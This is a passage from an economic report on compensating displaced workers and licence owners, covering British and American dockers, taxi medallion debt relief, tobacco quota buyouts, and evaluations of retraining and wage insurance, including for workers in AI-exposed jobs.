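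The requirement also makes some useful machines not worth buying. If a crane saves $300,000 a year in wages and costs $200,000 a year to own and run, the port gains $100,000. If the port must also hire someone it doesn't need for $150,000 a year, it loses $50,000 and will keep the old crane. The 1960 approach, which paid dockers directly, would let the port buy the machine and share the gain.

### Permanent jobs in Britain

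British dockers won guaranteed jobs. Many had once been hired by the day, not knowing whether they would have work the next. From 1947 the National Dock Labour Scheme, set up by law, limited dock work in the ports it covered to registered men. They had to turn up every day and take whatever work there was, in exchange for an attendance fee and a minimum weekly wage. Some London dockers disliked the scheme because they preferred irregular work with the chance of high pay.

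In 1967 the scheme gave registered dockers permanent jobs with particular employers. Even so, dockers at Tilbury, down the Thames from London, refused to handle container ships from January 1968 until April 1970.

Employers wanted fewer men but could not easily dismiss them, so dockers who volunteered to leave could get generous severance pay. In 1972 the unions won an agreement that ruled out compulsory redundancy. If a docker's employer went out of business and he did not want severance, another employer had to take him on.

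Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme in July 1989. Some ports dismissed all their registered dockers. El-Sahli and Upward put the number of redundancies between 1989 and 1992 at over 7,200.

### How British dockers fared over 40 years

El-Sahli and Upward used census records to study how the guarantee affected dockers. The records cover about 1 per cent of people in England and Wales and link each person's answers from one census to the next. In 1971 they included 397 dockers, and the economists found close matches for 361.

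They estimated each man's chance of being a docker from his age, marital status, education, region, local unemployment rate and other factors. They then compared each docker with up to 100 other manual workers who had nearly the same estimated chance but worked outside transport. The table shows the results for men they could still trace.

| Census | Other men with a job | Dockers with a job | Other men who had changed occupation since the last census | Dockers who had |
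|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 67% | 73% | 70% | 46% |
| 1991 | 41% | 40% | 60% | 71% |
| 2001 | 27% | 33% | 61% | 52% |
| 2011 | 17% | 16% | not available | not available |

Employment fell partly because the men were getting older; the average docker was 43 in 1971. In 1981, while the guarantee was in force, dockers were more likely than the other men to have a job and to be in the same occupation. After the scheme ended, many dockers moved to other work, but they were about as likely as the other men to be employed. Only the 1981 differences and the 1991 difference in changing occupation are too large to be easily explained by chance. The occupation figures cover only men with jobs at both censuses.

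The number of dockers in the country fell by almost half between 1971 and 1981. El-Sahli and Upward explain that this happened without mass unemployment because employers shrank the workforce mainly by hiring hardly anybody. Among 36 manual occupations, dock work had the lowest rate of people joining and one of the lowest rates of people leaving. Shrinking a workforce this way works over ten years but not over three.

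Port workers without the guarantee, such as clerks and crane mechanics, give some idea of what it added. In 1981 they were no more likely to have a job than similar men elsewhere, and by 2011 they were 7 percentage points less likely to have one, mostly because more of them had retired. The comparison is rough because containers affected their work differently.

British coal miners, whose industry collapsed in the 1980s, did much worse. Fieldhouse and Hollywood, cited by El-Sahli and Upward, found that only a third of the men who were miners in 1981 had jobs ten years later, compared with half of other men of the same age. Miners often lived where there was little other work, so the lack of a lasting job guarantee is only one possible reason they did worse.

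### What the comparison leaves out

El-Sahli and Upward say only that the dockers fared "no worse" than similar manual workers, not that they did well. Demand for unskilled men in Britain collapsed in the 1980s, and many of the men in the comparison group lost their jobs too. The study covered only 361 dockers, so it could also have missed a moderate loss. Its 1991 figures are consistent with dockers being 7 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have a job.

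The lack of earnings data in the census records is a more serious limitation. Dockers had been among the better-paid manual workers. A docker who had earned 30 per cent more than average and moved to a job with average pay would lose 23 per cent of his earnings, close to the loss of long-serving workers in Pennsylvania's mass layoffs. The study would count him as employed without recording that loss.

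For most dockers, though, the loss would have come late. Suppose a man was 43 in 1971, expected to work until 65 and kept his pay premium until 1989. At a 4 per cent discount rate, he would have received 88 per cent of the premium's present value before the scheme ended. A younger docker would have lost a larger share. The guarantee probably worked as well as it did mainly because it lasted for most of the remaining careers of the men it protected.

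The study also begins in 1971, when about a third of the dockers of the mid-1960s had already left. Those men may have had the best prospects elsewhere, in which case the study makes dockers look worse off than they were. But it could equally miss men whom the first closures pushed out. And a census taken every ten years does not show the unemployment of a man who lost his job in 1989 and found another 18 months later.

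The guarantee may have sent work to other ports. Felixstowe, on the east coast of England, was outside the scheme, so it did not have to employ registered dockers. In 1967 it had about 130 dockers, against more than 13,000 in London. Within a few years it was Britain's largest container port. Avoiding the scheme was part of its appeal, but London and Liverpool were also badly placed for containers because neither port had easy road and rail links and large ships had trouble reaching London's docks. London would probably have lost most of its trade under any labour rules, though perhaps more slowly.

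The losses are easier to see in port districts than among the dockworkers themselves. After accounting for the gap in 1961, employment in districts with a major port was 2 points lower than in other districts in 1981, 5 points lower in 2001 and still 4 points lower in 2011. Ports often had factories beside them, and containers let those factories move away, so the damage went far beyond the docks. The port districts of east London lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, around a fifth of their total.

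These district figures may overstate the effect of containers, because port districts had a different mix of industries and might have declined anyway. Yet people who already worked in port districts in 1971, but not in the ports themselves, later did almost as well as similar people elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that the missing jobs were mostly ones that younger people would have taken.

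### Who paid

Shippers paid for most of the American deals through charges on cargo, but the money came from what they saved on labour. West Coast labour costs fell from $4.94 a ton in 1960 to $3.31 in 1977, even though the hourly cost of a docker almost quadrupled. Shippers would have saved more without the guarantees if dockers had still accepted containers. If dockers had refused, shippers might have faced losses like those from the 134-day strike.

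In Britain, port employers had to keep paying dockers they no longer needed until the men agreed to leave. After the government abolished the scheme that required this, ports could dismiss them, and dockers who still had years to work bore more of the loss.

The deals reduced or threatened work for people they did not cover. B men and casuals got fewer hours when A men had first claim on the work, and warehouse workers could have lost their container jobs if the ILWU's 1972 terms had survived in court. In Britain, unregistered men could not work at a scheme port.

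The job losses fell mainly on people who would otherwise have become dockers. The ILWU's West Coast workforce fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), which credits joint limits on hiring with reducing the harm to regular workers. The roughly 5,000 jobs that disappeared had paid well and had been open to men without much schooling. The dockers' guarantees shifted much of the loss from experienced workers to young men who entered the labour market as demand for unskilled work was collapsing. By contrast, when cities switched to dial telephones, experienced operators lost most, while young women soon found other work.

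## When governments compensated owners of devalued licences

Dockers could hold up ships, so employers had a reason to share the savings with them. Taxi owners could not put similar pressure on ride-hailing companies, because the apps kept working even if taxis stopped. Owners who wanted compensation for their devalued licences had to ask a court or a government.

### Whether owners were owed anything

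The economic case against compensating owners is that buyers who know a permit may lose its value pay less for it, and this discount compensates them in advance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, applied this reasoning to New York using research first published in 1994. At 5 per cent interest, the income from leasing out a medallion for ever was worth $240,000, yet medallions were selling for $100,000. The income came entirely from the city's limit on cabs, so the analysis attributes the gap to the risk that the city would drop the limit. On this view, owners had paid a fair price for a risky asset and had no claim to compensation if it lost its value.

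Those figures imply a rent of $12,000 a year, or 12 per cent of the $100,000 price. In the formula for an income that may end, that 12 per cent is the sum of 5 per cent interest and a 7 per cent yearly chance of losing the rent. Cato says that buyers broke even if the income lasted 20 years, but with these numbers it takes about 11. Buyers may, however, have wanted a return higher than 5 per cent on something risky and slow to sell. If they wanted 12 per cent, the price included no allowance for deregulation.

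Cato adds that investors can protect themselves by owning other assets whose value doesn't fall at the same time. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, argued more generally in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that a promise of compensation encourages people to invest too much in things that a change in the law could make worthless. Suppose a permit earns $20,000 a year, buyers want an 8 per cent annual return, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the income ends. The permit is worth about $111,000. If the government promises to pay the full market price when the income ends, buyers can ignore the risk and will pay $250,000. The current owner gains the difference, and taxpayers bear the risk.

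Supporters of compensation reply that many owners were drivers who had put everything into one asset, mostly with borrowed money, and that the city had sold and advertised the permits. There is also a political argument. In *Dealing with Losers* (2014), the Canadian legal scholar Michael Trebilcock argued that people who expect to lose from a reform without compensation will often manage to block it, so a change that benefits everybody else may require paying them.

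### How the arguments fit New York's owners

The advice to diversify was easier for fleet investors to follow than for independent owners. Fleet investors could also own shares or buildings, while New York's rules limited independent owners to one medallion and, until 2016, made many of them drive it themselves. Fleets held about half of the city's 13,587 medallions, according to a city estimate reported in Gothamist's *Taxi drivers plead NYC offer better debt relief deal*.

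Drivers did not have to buy a medallion, though. They could lease a cab and invest any savings elsewhere. That would have been the better choice in 2014, but few drivers had much saved, and no bank would have lent them $900,000 to buy shares.

The price also didn't always include a discount for risk. People who bought around 1990 may have got Cato's discount, and they also had two decades of income. Those who paid $1 million at the peak got no discount, because they were counting on steady growth and almost no risk. Kaplow could answer that a government shouldn't insure people against paying too much. That normally seems right, but it is less convincing when the government is the seller. According to the Taxi Medallion Task Force, the city's taxi regulator (the TLC) noted in a 2013 presentation on its main accomplishments that medallion values had risen over 500 per cent since 2001.

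The city's responsibility as a seller is limited. The medallions it auctioned from 1996 made up under 14 per cent of the total, so most owners had bought from somebody else. Its advertising reached more owners than its auctions did.

Trebilcock's argument fits New York well until 2011. Mayor Ed Koch tried and failed to issue more medallions in 1985. Medallion owners and others sued over a new class of green cabs for the outer boroughs, which did not start work until 2014. Uber could operate without a vote for more medallions, so buying off the owners would have been unnecessary. The political case for compensation is strongest where a government has to change the law before the new competitor can operate.

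### Why American courts refused

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids governments to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Taxi licence owners in several cities argued that letting ride-hailing cars compete with them was such a taking.

Suska, in *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing*, sets out the tests medallion owners had to meet. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can be a taking if it goes too far. In 1978 it rejected a claim by the owner of Grand Central Terminal after New York blocked an office tower above the station. The Court told judges to consider how much a rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government has taken. In 1992 it added that a rule which leaves land with no economic use is normally a taking without further inquiry. Medallions kept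 some value, and the Court also warned in 1992 that new rules might make personal property worthless.

In most taxi cases, judges did not weigh these factors because they decided that the owners had no property for the government to take. After Minneapolis removed its cap on taxi licences, a federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that owners, who could still run their cabs, had no protected interest in the licences' market value or in a closed market. Another appeals court followed this reasoning in New Orleans, where the city had declared permits to be privileges and restricted their sale.

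An Illinois court had reached the opposite conclusion in 1991, after Chicago suspended transfers of taxi licences. It held that the licences were property because people owned them securely and could sell them. Suska finds the Minneapolis reasoning too formal, since whether something is property shouldn't depend on how severe the new rule is, but he still concludes that the owners' claim would fail.

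In October 2016, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled against Chicago's taxi medallion owners in their case over the city's decision to license ride-hailing companies. The city had not confiscated any medallions, and Judge Richard Posner wrote that the right to operate a taxi does not include a right to be free of competition. He compared a medallion to a licence to run a coffee shop, which doesn't let the owner stop a tea shop from opening.

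The ruling separates the permit from its scarcity rent, which was nearly all that buyers had paid for. Chicago's rules still allowed only medallion cabs to pick up passengers who hailed a car by hand or voice. Yet Suska reports that the average medallion sold for $247,000 in the ten months after the rules took effect, about 25 per cent less than in the ten months before, and that sales fell from 234 to 15. The decision makes sense as law, because otherwise any protected business could demand payment whenever a rival appeared. It also meant that American owners could get money only through politics. Suska thinks legislatures may do well to pay, because compensation can give regulators better incentives.

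### New York's debt relief

In January 2020 the Taxi Medallion Task Force recommended that the city help buy up and reduce drivers' loans, and that it consider buying back medallions. Buying back every medallion at the late-2019 median price of $200,000 would have cost about $2.7 billion, and roughly half of that would have gone to fleets. It would also have left the typical indebted driver with debt and no cab. Someone who owed $499,000 and sold to the city for $200,000 would still have owed $299,000.

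The drivers' union, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, wanted lenders to reduce the debts instead. Its plan limited each loan to $125,000 at no more than 4 per cent interest. If a borrower defaulted, the city would buy the medallion and resell it. The New York City Comptroller endorsed the plan in *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal* (2020).

In March 2021, Mayor Bill de Blasio offered a smaller, $65 million plan that would give each driver up to $20,000 towards a restructured loan and up to $9,000 towards monthly payments. The union said this would not persuade lenders to forgive debts of several hundred thousand dollars. Drivers then went on a 15-day hunger strike, joined by Zohran Mamdani, then a state assemblymember and now mayor.

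In November 2021, New York City reached an agreement with the taxi drivers' union and Marblegate, the investment firm that held the most medallion loans. TaxiPoint reported that Marblegate would cut each loan to $200,000. The city would pay off $30,000 of that, leaving the driver with a $170,000 loan at 5 per cent over 20 years and payments of no more than $1,122 a month. The city also guaranteed the remaining loan, so if a driver stopped paying, the lender would collect from a city-funded reserve and could not seize the driver's house.

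The guarantee programme did not open until September 2022, and lenders foreclosed in the meantime. THE CITY, a local news site, counted 253 foreclosed medallions in the three months from November 2021. Interest rates had also risen by the time the programme opened. New York then widened the guarantee to cover loans at up to 7.3 per cent over 25 years, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Medallion Relief Program* (2022).

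The next table compares the terms. The first row assumes that a driver with the median debt pays 4 per cent interest over 30 years, and the second assumes that the union's loan would have run for 20 years.

| Terms | Loan | Monthly payment | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median owner-driver's debt before relief | $499,000 | $2,382 | $858,000 |
| Union's proposal, 2020 | $125,000 | $757 | $182,000 |
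| Agreement of 2021 | $170,000 | $1,122 | $269,000 |
| Highest rate allowed from September 2022 | $170,000 | $1,234 | $370,000 |

The change in interest rates added about $100,000 to what a driver would repay over the life of the loan. Even so, the new payment was about half the old one, and most old loans had a balloon payment that few drivers could meet.

David Do, then the taxi commissioner, told the city council in February 2025 that the two programmes had together cancelled over $471 million of debt for 2,034 owners with 2,367 medallions (citymeetings.nyc, *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program*, 2025). The guaranteed version accounted for about $400 million of this. Only people with six or fewer medallions qualified, which excluded large fleets. The City of New York has since put the total at over $476 million.

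The city paid $65.7 million in grants and put $50 million into the reserve. The grants come to about $32,000 for each owner helped, and the total would reach $57,000 if defaults used up the whole reserve. The grants and reserve together are less than 14 per cent of the $855 million that the city collected from medallion auctions and sales taxes between 2002 and 2014.

The cancelled debt overstates what lenders gave up, because many of these loans were never going to be repaid in full. Gothamist put the price of a medallion at about $100,000 while the first programme was running, so a lender that foreclosed might have recovered little more than that. Under the later deal, it got $30,000 in cash and a guaranteed loan of $170,000. Part of the public money therefore went to lenders, including some whose loose lending had helped to create the problem. If anyone in New York learned to expect a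 rescue, it was probably the lenders. Medallion buyers don't seem to expect one, since prices have stayed near $100,000.

### Who defaulted and who never got in

By February 2025, 419 medallions in the guaranteed programme were at least 90 days behind on payments, and the city's partners had sold 45 defaulted ones. Judging by the grants paid by May 2024, roughly 2,050 medallions had joined, so about one in five had defaulted within two and a half years.

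Do told the council that the city had always expected some owners to default. The guarantee gives them a reason to. After two years of payments at the highest rate, an owner still owes about $165,000. If the medallion would sell for $100,000 and the lender can't claim any other assets, giving it up leaves the owner $65,000 better off on paper. The option to default may have been the most useful part of the deal for tired drivers in their sixties.

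If the city loses $65,000 on each of the 419 medallions, the total is about $27 million, a little over half the reserve. If the prospect of driverless taxis pushed the price down to $64,000, the same defaults would cost about $42 million, and many more owners would gain by defaulting.

Other drivers never got the choice, because the city could not force lenders to take part. Schisgall (2024), in *‘I Don’t See No Future’*, reported that 250 to 400 drivers were still shut out. Lorenzo Ponce had bought a medallion for $550,000 in 2009 with $100,000 down, and still owed more than $400,000 to OSK, a lender that had bought loans on a tenth of the city's active medallions. OSK announced that it would join the programme, sued the union two months later, and then withdrew both the lawsuit and its support for the deal.

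A lender could make more money by refusing the city's deal. If it had bought a $400,000 loan for $120,000 and the driver was managing to pay $3,000 a month, it would recover its money in 40 months and could keep collecting. Under the deal, it would have received about $79,000 by then, including the grant. A lender whose borrowers had stopped paying would have more reason to accept. So lenders had the least reason to help the drivers who had struggled hardest to keep up their payments.

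The union spent the next few years looking for new lenders to buy drivers out of these loans. About 200 of the loans remained in May 2025, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Bhairavi Desai, Executive Director of New York Taxi Workers Alliance* (2025), but the programme had closed the previous December, so those drivers could no longer get the grant or the guarantee. Another TLC rule for the programme took effect on 28 November 2026.

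The relief reached fewer people than the city had planned. PBS's *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers* reported that it would help 3,000 drivers who owed $550,000 on average. The average reduction was about $200,000 per medallion, which suggests that a typical loan in the programme had been closer to $400,000. The relief came too late for the more than 950 owners who had filed for bankruptcy by 2019.

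### Payments per licence in Australia

Two Australian states paid owners directly. Australia's constitution requires the federal government, but not the states, to pay fair terms for property it acquires, so both schemes were political choices. Unlike New York, the two states were dismantling their licence systems, which is closer to confiscation than anything Chicago did.

New South Wales legalised ride-hailing in December 2015 and offered taxi owners A$20,000 per licence for up to two licences, plus extra money for owners in hardship. Sydney licences had once sold for over A$400,000. Owners kept campaigning, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay A$150,000 for each Sydney licence as it removed the limit on licence numbers. Victoria abolished its licences in 2017 and paid A$100,000 for an owner's first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. It also had a hardship fund.

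| Scheme | Payment for one licence | Approximate peak price | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, first round | A$20,000 | A$400,000 (Sydney) | 5% |
| New South Wales, second round | A$150,000 | A$400,000 (Sydney) | 38% |
| Victoria, first licence | A$100,000 | A$500,000 (Melbourne) | 20% |
| Ireland, hardship payments | €3,000 to €15,000 | €100,000 (Dublin) | 3–15% |

Both states raised the money with a levy of about A$1 on each taxi or ride-hailing trip. This is arguably fair, because passengers were the main winners from ride-hailing and the levy takes back a small part of their gain. In early 2018 New York's apps and yellow cabs together carried nearly 900,000 trips a day, so a $1 levy would have raised about $327 million a year. That would have covered the grants and the reserve in a little over four months, but making up the roughly $11 billion that medallions had lost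 since their peak would have taken about 34 years.

A flat payment is easy to administer but poorly targeted. A Melbourne owner who had bought in 1985, long since repaid the loan and collected decades of rent got A$100,000. So did an owner who had borrowed A$400,000 in 2011 and still owed most of it. Limits on how many licences each owner could claim for helped a little by steering money away from big investors.

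### What Quebec and Ireland paid

When Quebec abolished taxi permits under a law passed in 2019, it set out to repay owners roughly what each had paid, at a total cost of around C$800 million. A levy of 90 cents a trip funded part of this. Montreal permits had sold for about C$200,000 at their peak.

This design refunded what each owner had paid, whether that was C$50,000 or C$200,000. It aimed the money at late buyers, who had lost the most and had had the least time to earn it back. It did not repay their interest or give long-standing owners the retirement money they had expected from selling. The drawback, which Kaplow identified, is that buyers would have had no reason to haggle if they had known that the government would refund whatever they paid. This matters much less for a one-off payment that nobody expected.

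Irish taxi licence owners had the weakest bargaining position. The High Court ruled in 2000 that the authorities could not limit taxi numbers to protect existing licence holders, and the government then opened the trade to anybody who qualified. Dublin licences had been selling for about IR£80,000, or €100,000, and new ones cost a small fraction of that. The government declined to compensate owners, but it set up a panel to consider cases of extreme personal hardship, such as widows living on the rent from a licence, and paid between €3,000 and €15,000 a person.

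The Irish scheme looks inexpensive, and a hardship test avoids paying people who have already profited from a licence. But €15,000 covers only 15% of a €100,000 loan, so the scheme relieved some poverty without doing much about the debts.

### Money from Uber

Australian owners and drivers also sued Uber in a class action, arguing that the company had set out to take their business while knowing that its service was illegal. This differs from claiming that a government owed them protection from competition. In March 2024, Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle with more than 8,000 people in four states, or about A$34,000 each before deductions for the lawyers and the litigation funder.

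The case covered drivers and operators as well as licence owners, so it reached people the buyouts had largely missed. It also made a company that had profited from the collapse pay part of the cost. It is hard to copy because it depended on Uber having started operating before the law allowed it. There is no equivalent claim when a technology is introduced legally, as most AI products are.

### Tobacco quotas and the people who rented them

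American tobacco quotas closely resembled taxi medallions. From the 1930s the federal government limited how much tobacco could be sold at a supported price, so the right to sell a given number of pounds became valuable. Many owners who no longer farmed rented their quotas to growers. By the early 2000s cheaper foreign tobacco and falling demand had shrunk the quotas and the income owners earned from them.

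Congress ended the tobacco quota system in 2004. It paid quota owners $7 for each pound of quota they held in 2002 and paid the people who grew the tobacco $3 a pound, both in ten yearly instalments. Cigarette makers and importers covered the cost, nearly $10 billion, through a charge based on market share. Because owners received the $7 as 70 cents a year, it was worth about $5.40 at a 5 per cent discount rate.

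Unlike most taxi buyouts, the quota buyout also paid growers who rented their quota. If a retired landowner rented 20,000 pounds of quota to a neighbour, the landowner got $140,000 and the neighbour $60,000. A farmer who owned and grew the same amount got the full $200,000. Drivers who rented a medallion in New York, or drove an owner's cab in Melbourne, usually got nothing from the equivalent schemes.

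One reason to exclude lease drivers is that they have no stranded asset to be compensated for. But tobacco growers who rented were in the same position, and Congress paid them because the change would disrupt their work. By that standard, New York's lease drivers have a claim too. A recent union survey found that drivers who lease or finance a medallion need $800 to $1,200 a week to cover their payments, Khalifeh reported in September 2026, and three of the four drivers who died at work that summer were on lease-to-own contracts.

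Since 2009, New York's yellow cab passengers have paid 50 cents on every ride to the city's transit authority, about $24 million a year in total. In October 2026 the union, Uber and Marblegate jointly asked the mayor and governor to put that money into a health fund for drivers, Nessen and Khalifeh reported. Divided among the city's 13,000 yellow cab drivers, it would come to about $1,800 each a year, whether they own a medallion or rent one. State lawmakers would have to approve the change.

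## What retraining, wage insurance and income support achieved

A skill, unlike a taxi medallion, has no past sale price to refund, so governments have mostly offered displaced workers training, an income while they search for work, or a supplement to lower pay in their next job. It is hard to tell whether this help works, because people who take it up differ from those who don't. The most reliable studies compare groups whose access to help depended on something close to chance, such as a lottery or a date of birth.

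### Retraining after losing a job to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was an American programme that ran from 1962 to 2022 for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers from a plant petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused the layoffs. If the investigator said yes, everyone who had lost a job there could get free training and up to three years of extended unemployment benefits, as long as they stayed in training.

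Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, could compare about 300,000 workers whose petitions went to lenient or strict investigators. Suppose lenient investigators approve 70 per cent of petitions and strict ones 50 per cent, and workers with lenient investigators earn an average of $10,000 more over ten years. The investigator changed the decision for only a fifth of the workers, so approval must have raised their earnings by about $50,000 on average (10,000 / 0.2).

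Hyman estimates that retraining raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained but more than made it up later. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In places with high unemployment, retrained workers were also 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry.

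The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date, since 62 per cent of the courses led to vocational certificates, which take less time than a college degree. Retraining can therefore leave workers with stranded skills a second time.

The programme was also expensive, offering about $10,000 a year for two years of training and $15,000 a year in benefits. Hyman estimates the return on all the costs, including lost earnings, at between 0 and 9.1 per cent a year. Because the benefits are a transfer from taxpayers to the worker, the return to the country as a whole was probably higher.

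An official 2012 evaluation was much less favourable. The research firm Mathematica and its partner compared people who took up TAA with similar people who claimed only unemployment benefits. According to Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, TAA participants were less likely to have a job in the first two years and still earned slightly less after four.

Timing probably explains much of the disagreement. The evaluation followed people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and many of them finished training as the 2008 recession began. Those who skipped training looked for work while the economy was still strong. Four years is also a short time to recover the earnings lost during a two-year course. The evaluators warned that the two groups might have differed in ways the records didn't show.

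Hyman's comparison is more convincing because workers did not choose their investigator. But it measures the effect on borderline cases, which one investigator would approve and another would deny. Workers whose plants had obviously closed because of imports may have gained more or less than the borderline workers did.

### General training and one-to-one help

Most displaced workers never qualified for TAA. They could go to a public job centre under the main federal workforce programme, which Congress renewed in 2014 as the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Jacobs reports that about 500,000 people a year take part in its two adult streams, one mainly for people on low incomes and one for people who have lost a job. About 200,000 of them get training vouchers, which cost around $500 million in total, or $2,500 each.

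Mathematica tested the programme between 2011 and 2013 by randomly assigning more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 centres to three groups. The first group could use only the basic services open to everyone, such as job listings. The second could also get intensive help from staff, including one-to-one career advice. The third could get all of that and apply for training money.

Intensive help raised earnings by between $3,300 and $7,100 over 30 months, or 7 to 20 per cent, depending on whether the researchers used surveys or official records. Its benefits exceeded its costs for both taxpayers and job seekers. People who could also get training money did no better than those with intensive help alone.

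The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) calls the training result inconclusive. Centres gave training money to only a minority of those eligible, and many people in the other groups paid for courses with money from elsewhere. If the share of people who train is 10 percentage points higher in one group than in another, and each trainee gains $5,000, the average difference between the groups is only $500, which a trial can easily miss. The trial is therefore only weak evidence against training, though it is good evidence for personal advice.

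The courses may be part of the problem. Jacobs cites research finding that about 40 per cent of trainees prepared for low-wage support jobs, often as nursing assistants earning less than $25,000 a year. Voucher holders also have to choose among some 75,000 courses with little information for comparing their results.

Few people use the programme to move into a different kind of work. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined 23 million records of people who left it between 2017 and 2024. Only about 5 per cent had received any training. Of those with good enough records, 45 per cent went back to their old industry and 27 per cent to their old occupation. Most moved to jobs with about as much routine work as before.

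Returning to the old occupation isn't necessarily a failure. German workers who did so after a plant closure had no extra losses, and a cashier may be right to take another job as a cashier. It becomes a problem if the occupation keeps shrinking and the worker is soon unemployed again.

Jacobs and Canedy found the best results among apprentices, who earn a wage while they train, but apprenticeships made up only 2 per cent of WIOA training in 2023–24. Some of the apprentices' success would probably have happened anyway, because they have an employer from the first day and employers choose the applicants they like best.

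### Retraining workers from jobs exposed to AI

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares each WIOA trainee from 2012 to 2024 with a similar person from a similarly exposed occupation who received only help with job hunting. Trainees from highly exposed occupations, such as customer service representatives and office clerks, earned about $1,000 more a quarter than their matches before 2020 and $3,000 more in 2022–2024.

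Most of the gain came from people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and less came from courses that taught people to work with AI. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues estimated an average gain of $1,470 a quarter, and about $1,040 for people training for an occupation highly exposed to AI.

A gain of $1,470 a quarter comes to nearly $5,900 a year, more than twice the cost of an average voucher. But trainees spent one or two quarters longer in the programme than the people they were paired with, and the typical trainee had earned about $40,000 a year. Someone who could otherwise have been working would give up $10,000 to $20,000, more than the voucher cost, and need two to three and a half years to earn it back.

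These gains may be overstated. Caseworkers decide who trains, and they may favour the most determined applicants, a trait the records don't measure. The comparison includes only people who had earnings in every quarter before and after the programme, although the result hardly changed when the researchers relaxed that rule. The data also cover only three quarters after training, which is too short to show whether the gains last. The gains from TAA took ten years to fade.

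Gains were largest in years when employers were desperate for staff. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues suggest that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. If AI causes mass layoffs, firms will have plenty of applicants. Most of these trainees had also lost their jobs before chatbots could do much of their work, so the study measures how well people from exposed occupations retrain and is weaker evidence about people whom AI has displaced.

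### Training for particular industries

Some training providers ask local firms in one industry which jobs are hard to fill, train people for those jobs in a few weeks or months, and then help them get hired. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations of such programmes, with 6,465 participants in total. Three of the evaluations followed people for at least five years.

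| Programme | Training | Latest gain in earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | 2 to 32 weeks, for jobs in IT, manufacturing, health care and other fields | 12%, six to seven years on | $4,459 to $7,527 |
| Project Quest, San Antonio | One to three years at a community college, mostly for health care | 15%, in the eleventh year | about $10,500, plus the college's own costs |
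| Year Up, for ages 18 to 24 | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mainly in IT and finance | 34%, in the fifth year | $23,135 |

Trainees earned more mainly because they got better jobs. The effect on whether they worked at all faded within a few years. Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains people for IT support, raised the share of its applicants working in that field by over 40 percentage points. Its net cost was $4,459 per person, and participants earned $28,661 more over five years.

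Two WorkAdvance providers first tried to place people in jobs straight away and later switched to training them first. The pattern of results suggests that placement alone would have achieved less. One provider, St. Nick's Alliance, had little effect on earnings and didn't cover its costs.

Becker's point that firms won't pay for general training helps explain these gains. Trainees without savings can't pay for it either, so worthwhile training doesn't happen. The programmes provide this training, with certificates that many employers recognise.

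All these programmes screened their applicants before the lottery. WorkAdvance providers required reading and maths at a sixth- to tenth-grade level or higher, tested for drugs, and made people attend interviews and information sessions. The gains are real for people who pass such screening, but offering the same course to every displaced worker would produce a smaller average gain.

Participants also differed from most workers with stranded skills. They were largely young or on low incomes, and many had no job when they applied, so they gave up little to train. A 55-year-old secretary has a higher wage to replace and fewer years to use a new certificate. Reviews of job programmes generally find weaker results for older workers.

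AI has also changed some of the jobs these courses prepared people for. Year Up, which had the largest gains, trained young people for entry-level work in IT and finance, where AI exposure is high and American firms have been hiring fewer beginners. Health care, Project Quest's field, looks safer for now.

### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, for a limited time. The US version was part of TAA and covered workers aged 50 or over. It paid half the difference for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Workers did not have to train. The table shows what someone who used to earn $50,000 would receive.

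| Pay in the new job | Yearly payment | Pay plus payment | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $2,500 | $47,500 | $5,000 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000, in the first year only | $40,000, then $30,000 | $10,000 |

The two payments of $5,000 compensate for only a small part of the loss. A 50-year-old who earns $10,000 a year less until 65 loses about $111,000 in present value at a 4 per cent discount rate. The payments are worth about $9,400, or 8 per cent of that.

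Wage insurance payments are more useful as a reason to go back to work soon. A worker might turn down a $40,000 job and hold out for $45,000, but the supplement would bring the first job's pay to $45,000. Waiting is risky because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) covers 76,500 people who lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. It compares those who had just turned 50 when they lost their jobs, and so were old enough for the insurance, with those slightly younger. The groups were otherwise almost identical, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 should come from the insurance.

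American disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To account for this, Hyman, Kovak and Leive looked at workers whose TAA petitions the government had refused. The disability rules also eased for these workers at 50, but they had no wage insurance, so the change in their employment at that age could be subtracted from the change among workers who qualified for it.

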